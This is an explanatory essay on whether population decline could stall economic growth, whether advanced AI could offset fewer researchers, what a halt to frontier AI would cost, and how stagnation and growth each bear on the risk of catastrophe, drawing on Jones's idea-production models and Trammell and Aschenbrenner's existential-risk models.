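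A plateau caused by depopulation is a problem for the 22nd century and later. If the population peaked in 2056 and immediately began to shrink by 1 percent a year, knowledge would be halfway to its ceiling between about 2105 and 2130. If the population peaked in 2085 and shrank by half a percent a year, knowledge would reach that point between about 2170 and 2220. Both ranges are too early, because real populations take decades to reach a steady rate of decline.

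Jones says in both versions of his paper that the results are not a forecast. He wanted to show that economists had neglected a possibility. Growth models had nearly always assumed a constant or growing population, which was reasonable for explaining the past.

### What the model leaves out

Fewer people would share the same machines and buildings, which might make each of them richer. In a 2017 model by Sasaki and Hoshida, which Jones discusses, income per person keeps growing for this reason, but they assume that capital never wears out. Jones puts actual wear at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, well above any likely rate of population decline. Most machines would therefore need replacing long before their users disappeared, and a smaller workforce would replace fewer of them. Land lasts, but Jones doubts that it would help much. He asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet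 of land and resources would be extremely rich. Crusoe presumably would not be, since he could farm only a few acres.

The outlook is worse if knowledge can be lost. Jones assumes that it never is, but notes that living standards would eventually fall, rather than level off, if knowledge decayed at a constant rate. New ideas arrive ever more slowly as the population shrinks, so the losses eventually exceed them. If people lost 0.1 percent of their knowledge each year, living standards would begin to fall after one to two centuries, by up to about 10 percent a century. Jones thinks that modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this, at least while living standards are still rising.

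A shrinking population also means fewer customers for new inventions. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a company invents something only if it expects enough sales to cover the cost, and research stops altogether if the population is too small. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that people have ideas in the course of ordinary work. That is plausible for small improvements to a factory or a farm, but much less so for a new drug or a new generation of chips, which cost billions to develop. Research of that kind might end well before the population reached zero.

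Economists who welcome low fertility are mostly thinking of its nearer-term effects. When fertility falls from a high level, the share of people of working age rises for a time, which can raise income per person. Marois and Lutz (2026) go further in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, and Nater (2026), in *Experts*, counts them among a growing number who find the alarm about birth rates unwarranted. In *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), David Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner call the effect on humanity's future "rather ambiguous". These views are compatible with Jones's, because low fertility could make a country richer for fifty years and still hold back the supply of ideas for the five hundred after that.

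Some theorists dispute the ceiling itself. Holger Strulik's *Long-run economic growth despite population decline* (2024), which cites Jones, states the disagreement in its title. Jones's result depends on the model containing nothing that can replace missing people indefinitely.

### Untapped talent

Since only a small share of people do research, the number of researchers can rise while the population falls. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, doubling the share of people in research makes up for 69 years of decline, and a tenfold increase makes up for 230 years.

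This only keeps the number of researchers from falling below today's level, and steady growth requires more. Raising the share of workers in research from one in a hundred to one in ten would sustain TFP growth of 1 percent a year for about 86 years if the population stayed constant, but for only about 63 years if it shrank by 1 percent a year.

Besides the untapped talent in India and Africa, there are many women to recruit, since in most countries far fewer women than men become inventors. Estimates of wasted talent are very uncertain, but round numbers can illustrate the possible scale. If one inventor in eight were a woman, and women then caught up without any men leaving, the number of inventors would rise by 75 percent, enough to offset 56 years of decline at 1 percent a year. If only a third of the people with a gift for research lived where they could use it, reaching the rest would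 then triple the number of inventors and offset another 110 years of decline.

Together these changes would give the world about five times as many researchers, and the countries concerned have excellent reasons to want them anyway. If the researchers all started work as the population began to shrink, and it kept shrinking, income would still level off, but at about 2.6 to 3.2 times its starting level instead of 1.6 to 1.9 times.

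Where children are born also affects how likely they are to become researchers. In IHME forecasts published in The Lancet, sub-Saharan Africa accounts for half of all births by 2100, and the share of births in low-income regions rises from 18 percent in 2021 to 35 percent. If schools there improve quickly, the supply of researchers could keep growing long after the world's population peaks. If they don't, the share of children with a realistic chance of becoming researchers could fall, and research effort would shrink faster than the population.

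### Schooling and cities

Better education could also make each researcher more productive. To offset a population decline of 1 percent a year, the average researcher would have to become 1 percent more effective every year. A total improvement of 50 percent would offset about 40 years of decline.

Jones explains why skill per person cannot keep growing forever except in a special case. In Jones's model, people gain skill by spending time learning, and the size of the gain depends on the skill people already have. If the gain rises less than in proportion to existing skill, skill levels off. If it rises more than in proportion, skill grows ever faster. Growth is steady only if the gain is exactly proportional, which means sixteen years of school would have to give each generation a constant percentage more skill than the same sixteen years gave its parents. Jones finds no evidence of this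 in data on individual workers. More plausibly, sixteen years of good schooling produces a highly skilled person in one generation and an equally skilled person in the next.

Urbanisation might also delay the plateau, a possibility Jones mentions. People in cities seem to produce more than their share of inventions, and cities can keep growing for a while even as the total population falls. The UN Population Division says more than half of the world's people live in urban areas, up from around a third in 1950, and projects about two-thirds by 2050.

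These shares limit how much urbanisation can do. Even if all ideas came from city dwellers, moving everybody else to a city would less than double the number of people having ideas, which would offset at most 69 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. The rise in the urban share to two-thirds by 2050 would offset less than 30 years. The true figures are probably much lower, because people outside cities have ideas too, and the most inventive among them are often the first to move. Very large cities might produce more ideas per person than small ones, which would increase the benefit somewhat, but cities will eventually shrink along with the population.

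### Populations beyond 2100

The ceiling depends on fertility over several centuries, which nobody can forecast well. Gietel-Basten and colleagues found that if world fertility converged to about 2.5 instead of 1.5, there would be 33 to 37 billion people by 2200, provided that people kept living longer. That world would have plenty of potential researchers, and the concern would be how to feed everyone. A fertility rate of 2.5 now looks unlikely for the world as a whole, but the two scenarios differ by just one child per woman. Fertility could also turn out lower than expected. The same study points to sizeable populations in which most people want about one child and fertility is between 0.6 and 0.8.

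Forecasts for 2100 have changed a lot in ten years, with the UN raising its estimate of the chance that population will peak by then from 30 to 80 percent. A forecast for 2300 leaves two more centuries for changes in religion, medicine, family life or government policy. This uncertainty should make anyone hesitant to call the ceiling certain, but it is not by itself a reason for optimism, because some of these changes would lower fertility further.

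A population could also shrink for a long time and then stabilise. Jones stresses the difference between a low population and a shrinking one. If the world settled at 2 billion people, growth would keep slowing but would never reach a ceiling. That is a fifth of the peak population, but the world had no more people than that in the 1920s, when it was producing many inventions. Growth would stop at a ceiling only if fertility stayed below replacement almost everywhere for centuries.

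## Is advanced AI the main way out of stagnation?

Advanced AI could break the link between births and research effort (N in the idea production equation). The supply of artificial researchers depends on computing power and on how efficiently algorithms use it, so a company can add more by running more copies, without waiting about 25 years for a newborn to finish training.

AI would not have to add much to research effort to keep TFP growing at 1 percent a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, that requires research effort to grow by about 2.7 percent a year. If the number of human researchers shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, AI has to raise effective research effort per researcher by roughly 3.2 percent a year, doubling it every 22 years. That is far less than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster.

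The inputs to AI currently grow much faster than this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. They also show that if laboratories spend efficiently, research effort grows at the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending.

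If AI input tripled every year (a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent) while human research shrank by 0.5 percent a year, AI would need only about 3 percent of the world's research spending to keep TFP growing at 1 percent. An input can't keep tripling every year for long. If AI input grew by 10 percent a year instead, AI would need a share of about 30 percent. The share is the weak point in this calculation, because people often spend less of their budget on something that quickly gets cheaper, even while using far more of it.

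### Explosive growth

Some economists think AI could do much more than prevent stagnation. In their models, ideas raise output, output pays for more AI researchers, and those researchers produce more ideas. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas leads to an m percent rise in research effort. Leaving out constants, the idea production equation becomes:

growth of A = α · A^(λm − β)

If λm is greater than β, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, m has to exceed about 2.7, which means that doubling the stock of ideas has to raise research effort more than sixfold. Human research effort rises far less than that, since people have tended to have fewer children as they got richer. AI research effort might rise enough, because new ideas can make chips cheaper, improve algorithms and enlarge the economy that funds both.

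Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out conditions for this kind of growth in 2017. In their model, it is possible if AI completely automates the production of both goods and ideas, although bottlenecks may prevent it. Tom Davidson drew more attention to the possibility of "explosive" growth, about ten times as fast as today's, in 2021, as did Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023.

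Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research might not do so by itself.

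Forecasts of how AI would improve itself are partly guesswork. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and 80 percent for producing more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They estimate that λ/β is about 1 for AI algorithms, compared with 0.375 for the whole economy in the example above. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Gaining one point on this index requires algorithms roughly 15 percent more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point also increases research effort by about 15 percent.

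The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity gain, but also that the gain per point is rising. On this evidence, an intelligence explosion had not begun. But a research tool can fall well short of causing one and still add 3.2 percent a year, if it works as well in other fields as it does in AI.

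### Weak links

AI might not work as well in other fields, because research consists of many tasks and some are much harder to automate than others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), he and Christopher Tonetti calculate how much output rises if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes:

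gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that went to the automated tasks, and σ (not the σ in Jones's ceiling formula) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 2 percent. If AI did half of all paid work, worth a third of the economy, infinitely well, output would rise by only about 19 percent.

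This result depends on the people whose work AI takes over not doing anything else useful. Over a few years that may be nearly right. Over a century, new researchers can train for whatever tasks are left, and if AI takes over nine tenths of research, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task. Putting this into the same model with σ at 0.3 gives:

| Share of research that AI does infinitely well | Gain in research effort if people stay where they were | Gain if they move to the remaining tasks |
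|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times |

Stagnation develops slowly enough for people to change jobs, so weak links are a better argument against an economic explosion in the 2030s than against AI as a remedy for stagnation. They do show that automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a one-off gain. To add 3.2 percent a year indefinitely, AI has to keep taking over more of research. The share of research tasks that only humans can do has to halve about every 31 years if people move to the remaining tasks, and about every 9 years if they don't. Even at the slower pace, humans would be doing only about a tenth of today's research tasks after a century.

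Benjamin Jones (not Charles) studies the same problem field by field. In his model (Jones 2025), the benefit of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The benefit may therefore be very different for cancer drugs than for software, since a clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future US economy. If automation continues in its historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti warn that the draft's numbers may change,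 and by May they had raised growth in the faster scenario to 13 percent around 2040. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

But all these simulations assume a population that grows by 1 percent a year, so they are weak evidence on whether AI can replace missing people. The more useful result is that if 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If people stopped getting better, growth would stop too, though at a much higher standard of living. So AI that could do *almost* everything would postpone stagnation for a long time, but stagnation would still be possible.

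### What AI does for research so far

AI has done the most in software, so software gives an early test of how far large gains in some tasks carry through to finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

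With all the tools available, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 2.8 times as many sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four app marketplaces the researchers checked. People still have to review the code and decide what is worth releasing, and customers have to want it. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use.

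The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and it excludes software that companies write for their own use. Its results probably apply more to the present than to the next decade, since the tools improved a lot even during the study. Autocomplete tools raised the number of recorded changes by only 40 percent, compared with 180 percent once developers also used tools that write code on their own. A 30 percent gain is still valuable, because if AI raised research effort by that much in every field, it would provide about eight years of the growth needed in the example.

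In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their AI budget, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have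 preferred their own way of answering the question. But the failures were mostly of judgement, as one would expect if judgement is a weak link.

AI models' judgement may be improving, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human AI researchers. Models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in such results, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

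AI research may advance furthest first in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof without human judgement. Experts still have to read proofs that nobody has formalised, which is slow. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come soon in easily checked fields such as mathematics, games and software than in all fields. Faster progress in those fields would help mathematicians greatly, but TFP depends mostly on messier work, such as making a new battery that lasts ten years in a car.

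AI has hardly affected the economy as a whole so far. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that it would raise US TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Acemoglu relied on studies of early chatbots and autocomplete, so his estimate of AI's effect on individual tasks is now out of date. His doubt about the total effect has held up better. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year.

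### One technology among many

The investor Peter Thiel said in 2025 that little besides AI was breaking the stagnation. If he is right, a halt would remove most of the progress visible today. But it is hard to know which technologies will matter in the 22nd century, when a plateau would become a danger. Someone in 1875 would probably have failed to name the ones that mattered in 2025.

On the opposing view, AI is one of many general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change most industries. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's evidence for this view. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and electric light, antibiotics, computers and the internet do not seem to have changed that long-run rate. An ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best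 machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen in proportion.

Jones does not think AI is ordinary. In an earlier abstract, Jones called AI "simply the latest of these general purpose technologies" but added that there is a case for this time being different. Slides for a May 2026 talk by Jones also included a pessimistic reading of the history, in which the great inventions kept growth from slowing and AI might keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

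That reading partly supports both sides. If steady growth needs a new great technology every few decades, banning one would slow growth, even if that technology would never have caused a growth explosion. But electricity, antibiotics and computers came from different fields, so probably no single technology is indispensable. Unlike those technologies, advanced AI could itself invent new ones.

### The other ways out

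Family policy is the most direct remedy for a shrinking population, but it does little to keep growth steady. Raising fertility from about 1.8, the rate behind the decline in the example, to 2.1 would provide only 0.5 of the 3.2 percentage points needed, or about a sixth. If births had to provide all the growth in research effort, women would need to have about 4.6 children on average, and a population of 10 billion would pass 140 billion within a century.

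Slightly larger families would be enough to avoid a plateau, since living standards have no upper limit if the population stays constant. They would require no new technology. But Geruso and Spears found that low fertility has so far persisted, and it would take a generation before any extra children could become researchers.

The other remedies multiply the research that a given population can do. The table shows how long each could sustain TFP growth of 1 percent a year if the population shrank by 0.5 percent a year. The sizes are guesses, chosen to be optimistic but not absurd:

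| Remedy | Assumed effect | Years of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing untapped talent into research | 5 times as many researchers | 51 |
| Longer healthy lives | Careers of 60 years instead of 40 | 13 |
| Better research institutions | Each year's research yields twice as much | 29 |
| Enhancing human intelligence | 17 times as many exceptionally able people | 89 |

Recruiting untapped talent is the most dependable of these because it requires providing schools and jobs and removing barriers, which many countries already know how to do, but it would still take decades.

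Longer lives have a small effect in the table because making careers 50% longer adds only 50% more researchers. Much longer lives would help more. If nobody died of old age or disease, a population with a fertility rate of 1.5 would nearly double and then level off, since each new generation would add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Medicine is nowhere near this. Conversable Economist suggests that the health gains from AI-based research might matter more to people than the gains to growth, so a halt could also slow progress toward longer lives.

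Institutional reform could take effect fastest. Scientists spend a lot of time writing grant applications, and committees tend to favour safe projects. Governments could change both within a few years, although nobody knows whether such reforms would double research output or raise it by a tenth. If Fort and colleagues are right that firms have become worse at growing from their ideas, stronger competition might also raise growth without any more research.

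Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, largely because they hope smarter people could work out how to build superintelligence safely. The 17 in the table comes from the bell curve. If the average IQ rose by 15 points, about 17 times as many people would score above 145. However, IQ is not the same as research talent, and no existing method could raise the average by nearly that much. Embryo selection would help only people born afterwards, and many people would object to it. Methods that work on adults would be quicker but are even more speculative.

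If all four remedies worked as assumed and were used one after another, they would sustain steady growth for about 180 years. Without enhancement, steady growth would last a little over 90 years. Growth would then start to slow, since each gain happens only once.

AI could sustain growth for much longer. If computing power grew another 100-million-fold and research effort rose in proportion, steady growth would continue for nearly 600 years. But research effort is very unlikely to rise that much, because weak links would hold it back, and the last 100-million-fold gain did not raise growth above 2 percent. AI also has its own limits. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the economy might grow too slowly to keep paying for larger AI systems, in which case stagnation would hinder the AI progress needed to end it.

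Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for the very long run, where AI is probably the largest remedy and perhaps the only one that could keep growth steady for many centuries. It is doubtful for the next hundred years, because developing more talent, improving institutions and having somewhat larger families could together provide most of the same benefit if governments pursued them seriously.

### Growth with a frozen frontier

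After a halt, firms would keep finding new uses for existing AI models. They would reorganise their work around the models, connect them to other software and run many more copies. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If the halt exempted specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, those tools could keep improving.

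How much growth this would bring is anybody's guess, but the model can show what a fairly large gain would do. Suppose that the number of human researchers shrinks by 0.5 percent a year and TFP growth starts at 1 percent. Without a halt, AI adds 3.2 percent a year to research effort throughout. With a halt, existing models gradually double research effort over 30 years and then add nothing more:

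| | No help from AI | Halt, existing models in use | No halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth after 30 years | 0.57% | 0.86% | 1% |
| TFP growth after 100 years | 0.26% | 0.32% | 1% |
| Income per person after 100 years | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Eventual ceiling | 2.5 times | 3.1 times | None while AI keeps adding effort |

For the first 30 years, the halt would be hard to see in the growth figures. After a century, people would be about 30 percent poorer than they would have been without the halt, though nearly twice as rich as when it began. Existing models would raise the eventual ceiling by about a quarter but not remove it.

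A historical calculation by Jones and Tonetti suggests that the loss could be larger. They estimate that US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even if the machines doing those tasks had kept improving at their usual rate. The figure is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses automated each year, and other assumptions about σ lower it to 57 percent or raise it above 100 percent. In agriculture, the estimated loss was only 28 percent. An AI halt would also be much milder than this freeze. It would stop developers from building more capable models, but businesses could keep automating tasks with existing models and other machines.

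Existing AI could also free people for research. If it took over enough office work to raise the share of workers in research from 1 to 10 percent, that alone would sustain TFP growth of 1 percent a year for about 73 years. The displaced workers would need the talent and training for research, and someone would have to pay them. How much existing AI could help also depends on what the halt forbids. A ban on more capable models would still let firms run existing ones on more and more chips, whereas a limit on chips would also cap the number of copies they could run.

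## Does standing still raise the chance of catastrophe?

In the last example, people living a century after a halt began would be nearly twice as rich as people were at its start, and few of them would call that a catastrophe. The danger version of premise 3 is about what might happen to them and their descendants while the halt lasts.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that stagnation can raise the chance of catastrophe, because humanity might invent the means to destroy itself and then stop inventing before it had good defences. He compares this to climbing a sheer cliff without a rope. Climbers who stop halfway eventually tire and fall, so they are only safe at the top. A stagnant civilisation with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would likewise stay in danger for as long as it was stuck.

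The argument works even if nobody invents a new weapon. Known techniques for making pathogens would keep getting cheaper and spreading to more laboratories, while a vaccine against whole families of viruses might need discoveries that a stagnant world never makes. But the argument assumes that the danger would not fade by itself and that more technology would reduce it. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing. It treats the choice between stasis and progress as a trade-off between two risks, and says stasis isn't necessarily the more dangerous.

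### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a condition, such as living with nuclear weapons. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from making a change, however long one waits first.

The first nuclear test, in 1945, carried a transition risk. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated beforehand that it would not. Waiting another year would have given them time to check the calculation without making the test itself more dangerous. Since then, the world has faced the state risk of nuclear war, which grows with every year that missiles stay on alert.

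Delay therefore adds state risk, but it leaves transition risk unchanged, or lowers it if people use the time to prepare. Advanced AI carries transition risk when people build the first system more capable than any person, and state risk for as long as they live in a world full of such systems.

### The arithmetic of waiting

If the chance of catastrophe is h each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

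1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls, catastrophe is practically certain in the end. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a millennium. At 0.01 percent a year, the totals are about 1 percent and 9.5 percent.

But hazards can fall without new technology. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because governments agreed to dismantle them. If the annual chance of catastrophe started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total chance over all future time would be only about 13 percent. Permanent stagnation therefore guarantees catastrophe only if politics and better habits can't keep reducing the danger.

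### How dangerous is the present?

Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are the easiest to bound because humanity has survived them for so long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned that if nature had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humans each year, our species would have had about a 10 percent chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the yearly chance is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, a thousand years of stagnation would add about a 0.1 percent chance of natural extinction.

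There is no comparable record for dangers that people create. Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long would be about 45 percent.

Estimates of these dangers therefore rely on judgement. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed the figure of 0.1 percent a year in his 2006 review of climate policy to decide how much to discount the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own probabilities for the next century, including 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median estimates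 were 1 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.55 percent for nuclear war. The superforecasters' were 0.01 percent and 0.074 percent.

The table converts these figures to yearly hazards and assumes that the hazards stay constant:

| Danger and source | Per year | Over a century | Over a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, upper bound | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
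| Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, specialists | 0.02% | 2% | 18% |
| Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, Ord | 0.035% | 3.4% | 29% |
| All causes, Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Ord's figure is about thirty times the superforecasters', partly because he also counts collapses from which humanity never recovers, while the tournament figure covers only extinction. But the tournament's specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions and still disagreed widely after months of debate. A century of stagnation therefore looks nearly safe by the superforecasters' estimate but alarming by Ord's.

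All of these forecasters presumably expected biology to keep advancing. If it stopped, some of the dangers they considered would never arise. Ord's estimate of the total risk from everything except AI is about 9 percent a century, close to Stern's figure, but more than half of it comes from unforeseen dangers and a miscellaneous category that includes future technologies. General stagnation would prevent some of these dangers, but an AI halt might not, because biologists could continue their work.

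### Why growth might lead to safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give MacAskill's argument a mathematical form and criticise earlier research for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. An earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets out the model in detail. They revised the paper again in January 2026.

It begins with state risk alone. Each level of technology, A, has its own yearly hazard, δ(A). A civilisation passes through the levels in order, so its total danger depends on the hazard at each level and the time it spends there:

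X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent per unit of technology. X is the cumulative hazard, and the chance of surviving is e^(−X).

Suppose a civilisation spends a century at each of three levels of technology, with yearly hazards of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02 percent, and is safe afterwards. Its cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, which gives about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. If it moves twice as fast, it spends 50 years at each level, and the chance falls to about 8 percent. Danger would rise sooner, even though the civilisation would be more likely to avoid catastrophe overall.

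A temporary acceleration of technology does no harm if the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, because catastrophe is then certain with or without it. If the risk does fall towards zero, accelerating helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the century's other dangers again.

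In the state-risk model, a higher peak of danger is a stronger reason to pass through it quickly, provided that everyone has to cross it eventually. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding through would probably stop making sense if the peak were high enough. That objection holds if people can avoid the peak or use the time before it to lower it.

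### Safety as a luxury

The simple model doesn't explain why more advanced technology would ever be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. Consumption is A · x, where x is the fraction of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. The yearly hazard is:

δ = c · A^a · x^b

In their example, a is 1, b is 2, and c is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling technology doubles the hazard if people spend nothing on safety. A society with twice the technology could instead keep consumption where it was by setting x to one half and spending the rest on safety. The hazard would then be 2 × ¼, or half its original level.

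Richer societies have more reason to make this trade. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, while a longer life becomes more valuable as living standards rise. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, the planner spends enough to make the hazard fall. The paper calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

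The hazard falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly as people get richer. Economists measure this with an exponent, γ, which has to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate in macroeconomics. In their simulation, the hazard starts at Stern's 0.1 percent a year, begins to fall in about 25 years, and eventually declines by only about 0.4 percent of its value each year. Civilisation then has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

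They calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points. The same numbers show what a stall would cost. If all technology stopped at today's level for a while and then resumed its old path, the chance of survival would be:

| Length of the stall | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 10 years | 64% |
| 100 years | 59% |
| 1,000 years | 24% |
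| Forever | 0% |

A short stall adds very little to the chance of catastrophe, even with a hazard as high as Stern's. The model gives much stronger support to MacAskill's worry about a thousand-year stagnation than to alarm about a pause.

In this model, very slow growth can make catastrophe as certain as no growth would. For survival to be possible with the example's parameters, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, which means increasing more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. In Jones's model, with β at 2 and constant research effort, technology eventually grows only with the square root of time, or about 1.4-fold per doubling. With a stable population, living standards would not plateau, but catastrophe would still become certain over many centuries.

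That conclusion seems too strong, because the parameters are illustrative and the planner can reduce danger only by spending on safety. If danger also falls as institutions mature or rival powers learn to trust each other, slow growth would not make catastrophe inevitable.

### From the 2020 version to the 2025 version

In the model from the original paper, which Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote alone, inventors choose between making ordinary technology and safety technology, and danger rises with the size of the economy. Faster growth raises the danger at first, but people sooner become rich enough to devote far more research to safety. Aschenbrenner warned in the abstract that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity".

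Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft included the gloomier possibility that catastrophe may be unavoidable at any rate of growth if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon brings diminishing returns. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the solo paper, found some common objections weak and others strong, and concluded that the paper should not change readers' views much.

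The joint versions add transition risk and simplify the model of technology, which advances at a given rate while the planner decides how much consumption to give up. The December 2025 abstract is more careful than the solo paper's, concluding that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

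A positive rate could be lower than today's, so someone can accept this result and still want technology to slow down. But the result rules out stopping forever, at least while some state risk remains.

### When faster is more dangerous

Transition risk, the danger created by developing new technologies, weakens the case for speed. Suppose each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed chance of destroying civilisation. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running the most dangerous ones would reduce it. Speed increases the total risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. That could happen if regulators can study only a few technologies at a time, or if mistakes in one field make accidents in another harder to contain.

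A simple version shows why there can be a safest speed. Let g be the growth rate, s the yearly state risk, and k · g² the yearly transition risk. The time needed to cover a given distance in technology, D, is D/g. The total danger on the way is:

X = D · (s/g + k · g)

Halving the growth rate doubles the state risk, because the journey takes twice as long, but halves the transition risk, because the yearly risk is a quarter as large for twice as long. The total is lowest when g = √(s/k), where the two risks are equal. If transition risk is currently nine times as large as state risk, the safest growth rate is a third of today's. If it is a hundred times as large, the safest is a tenth.

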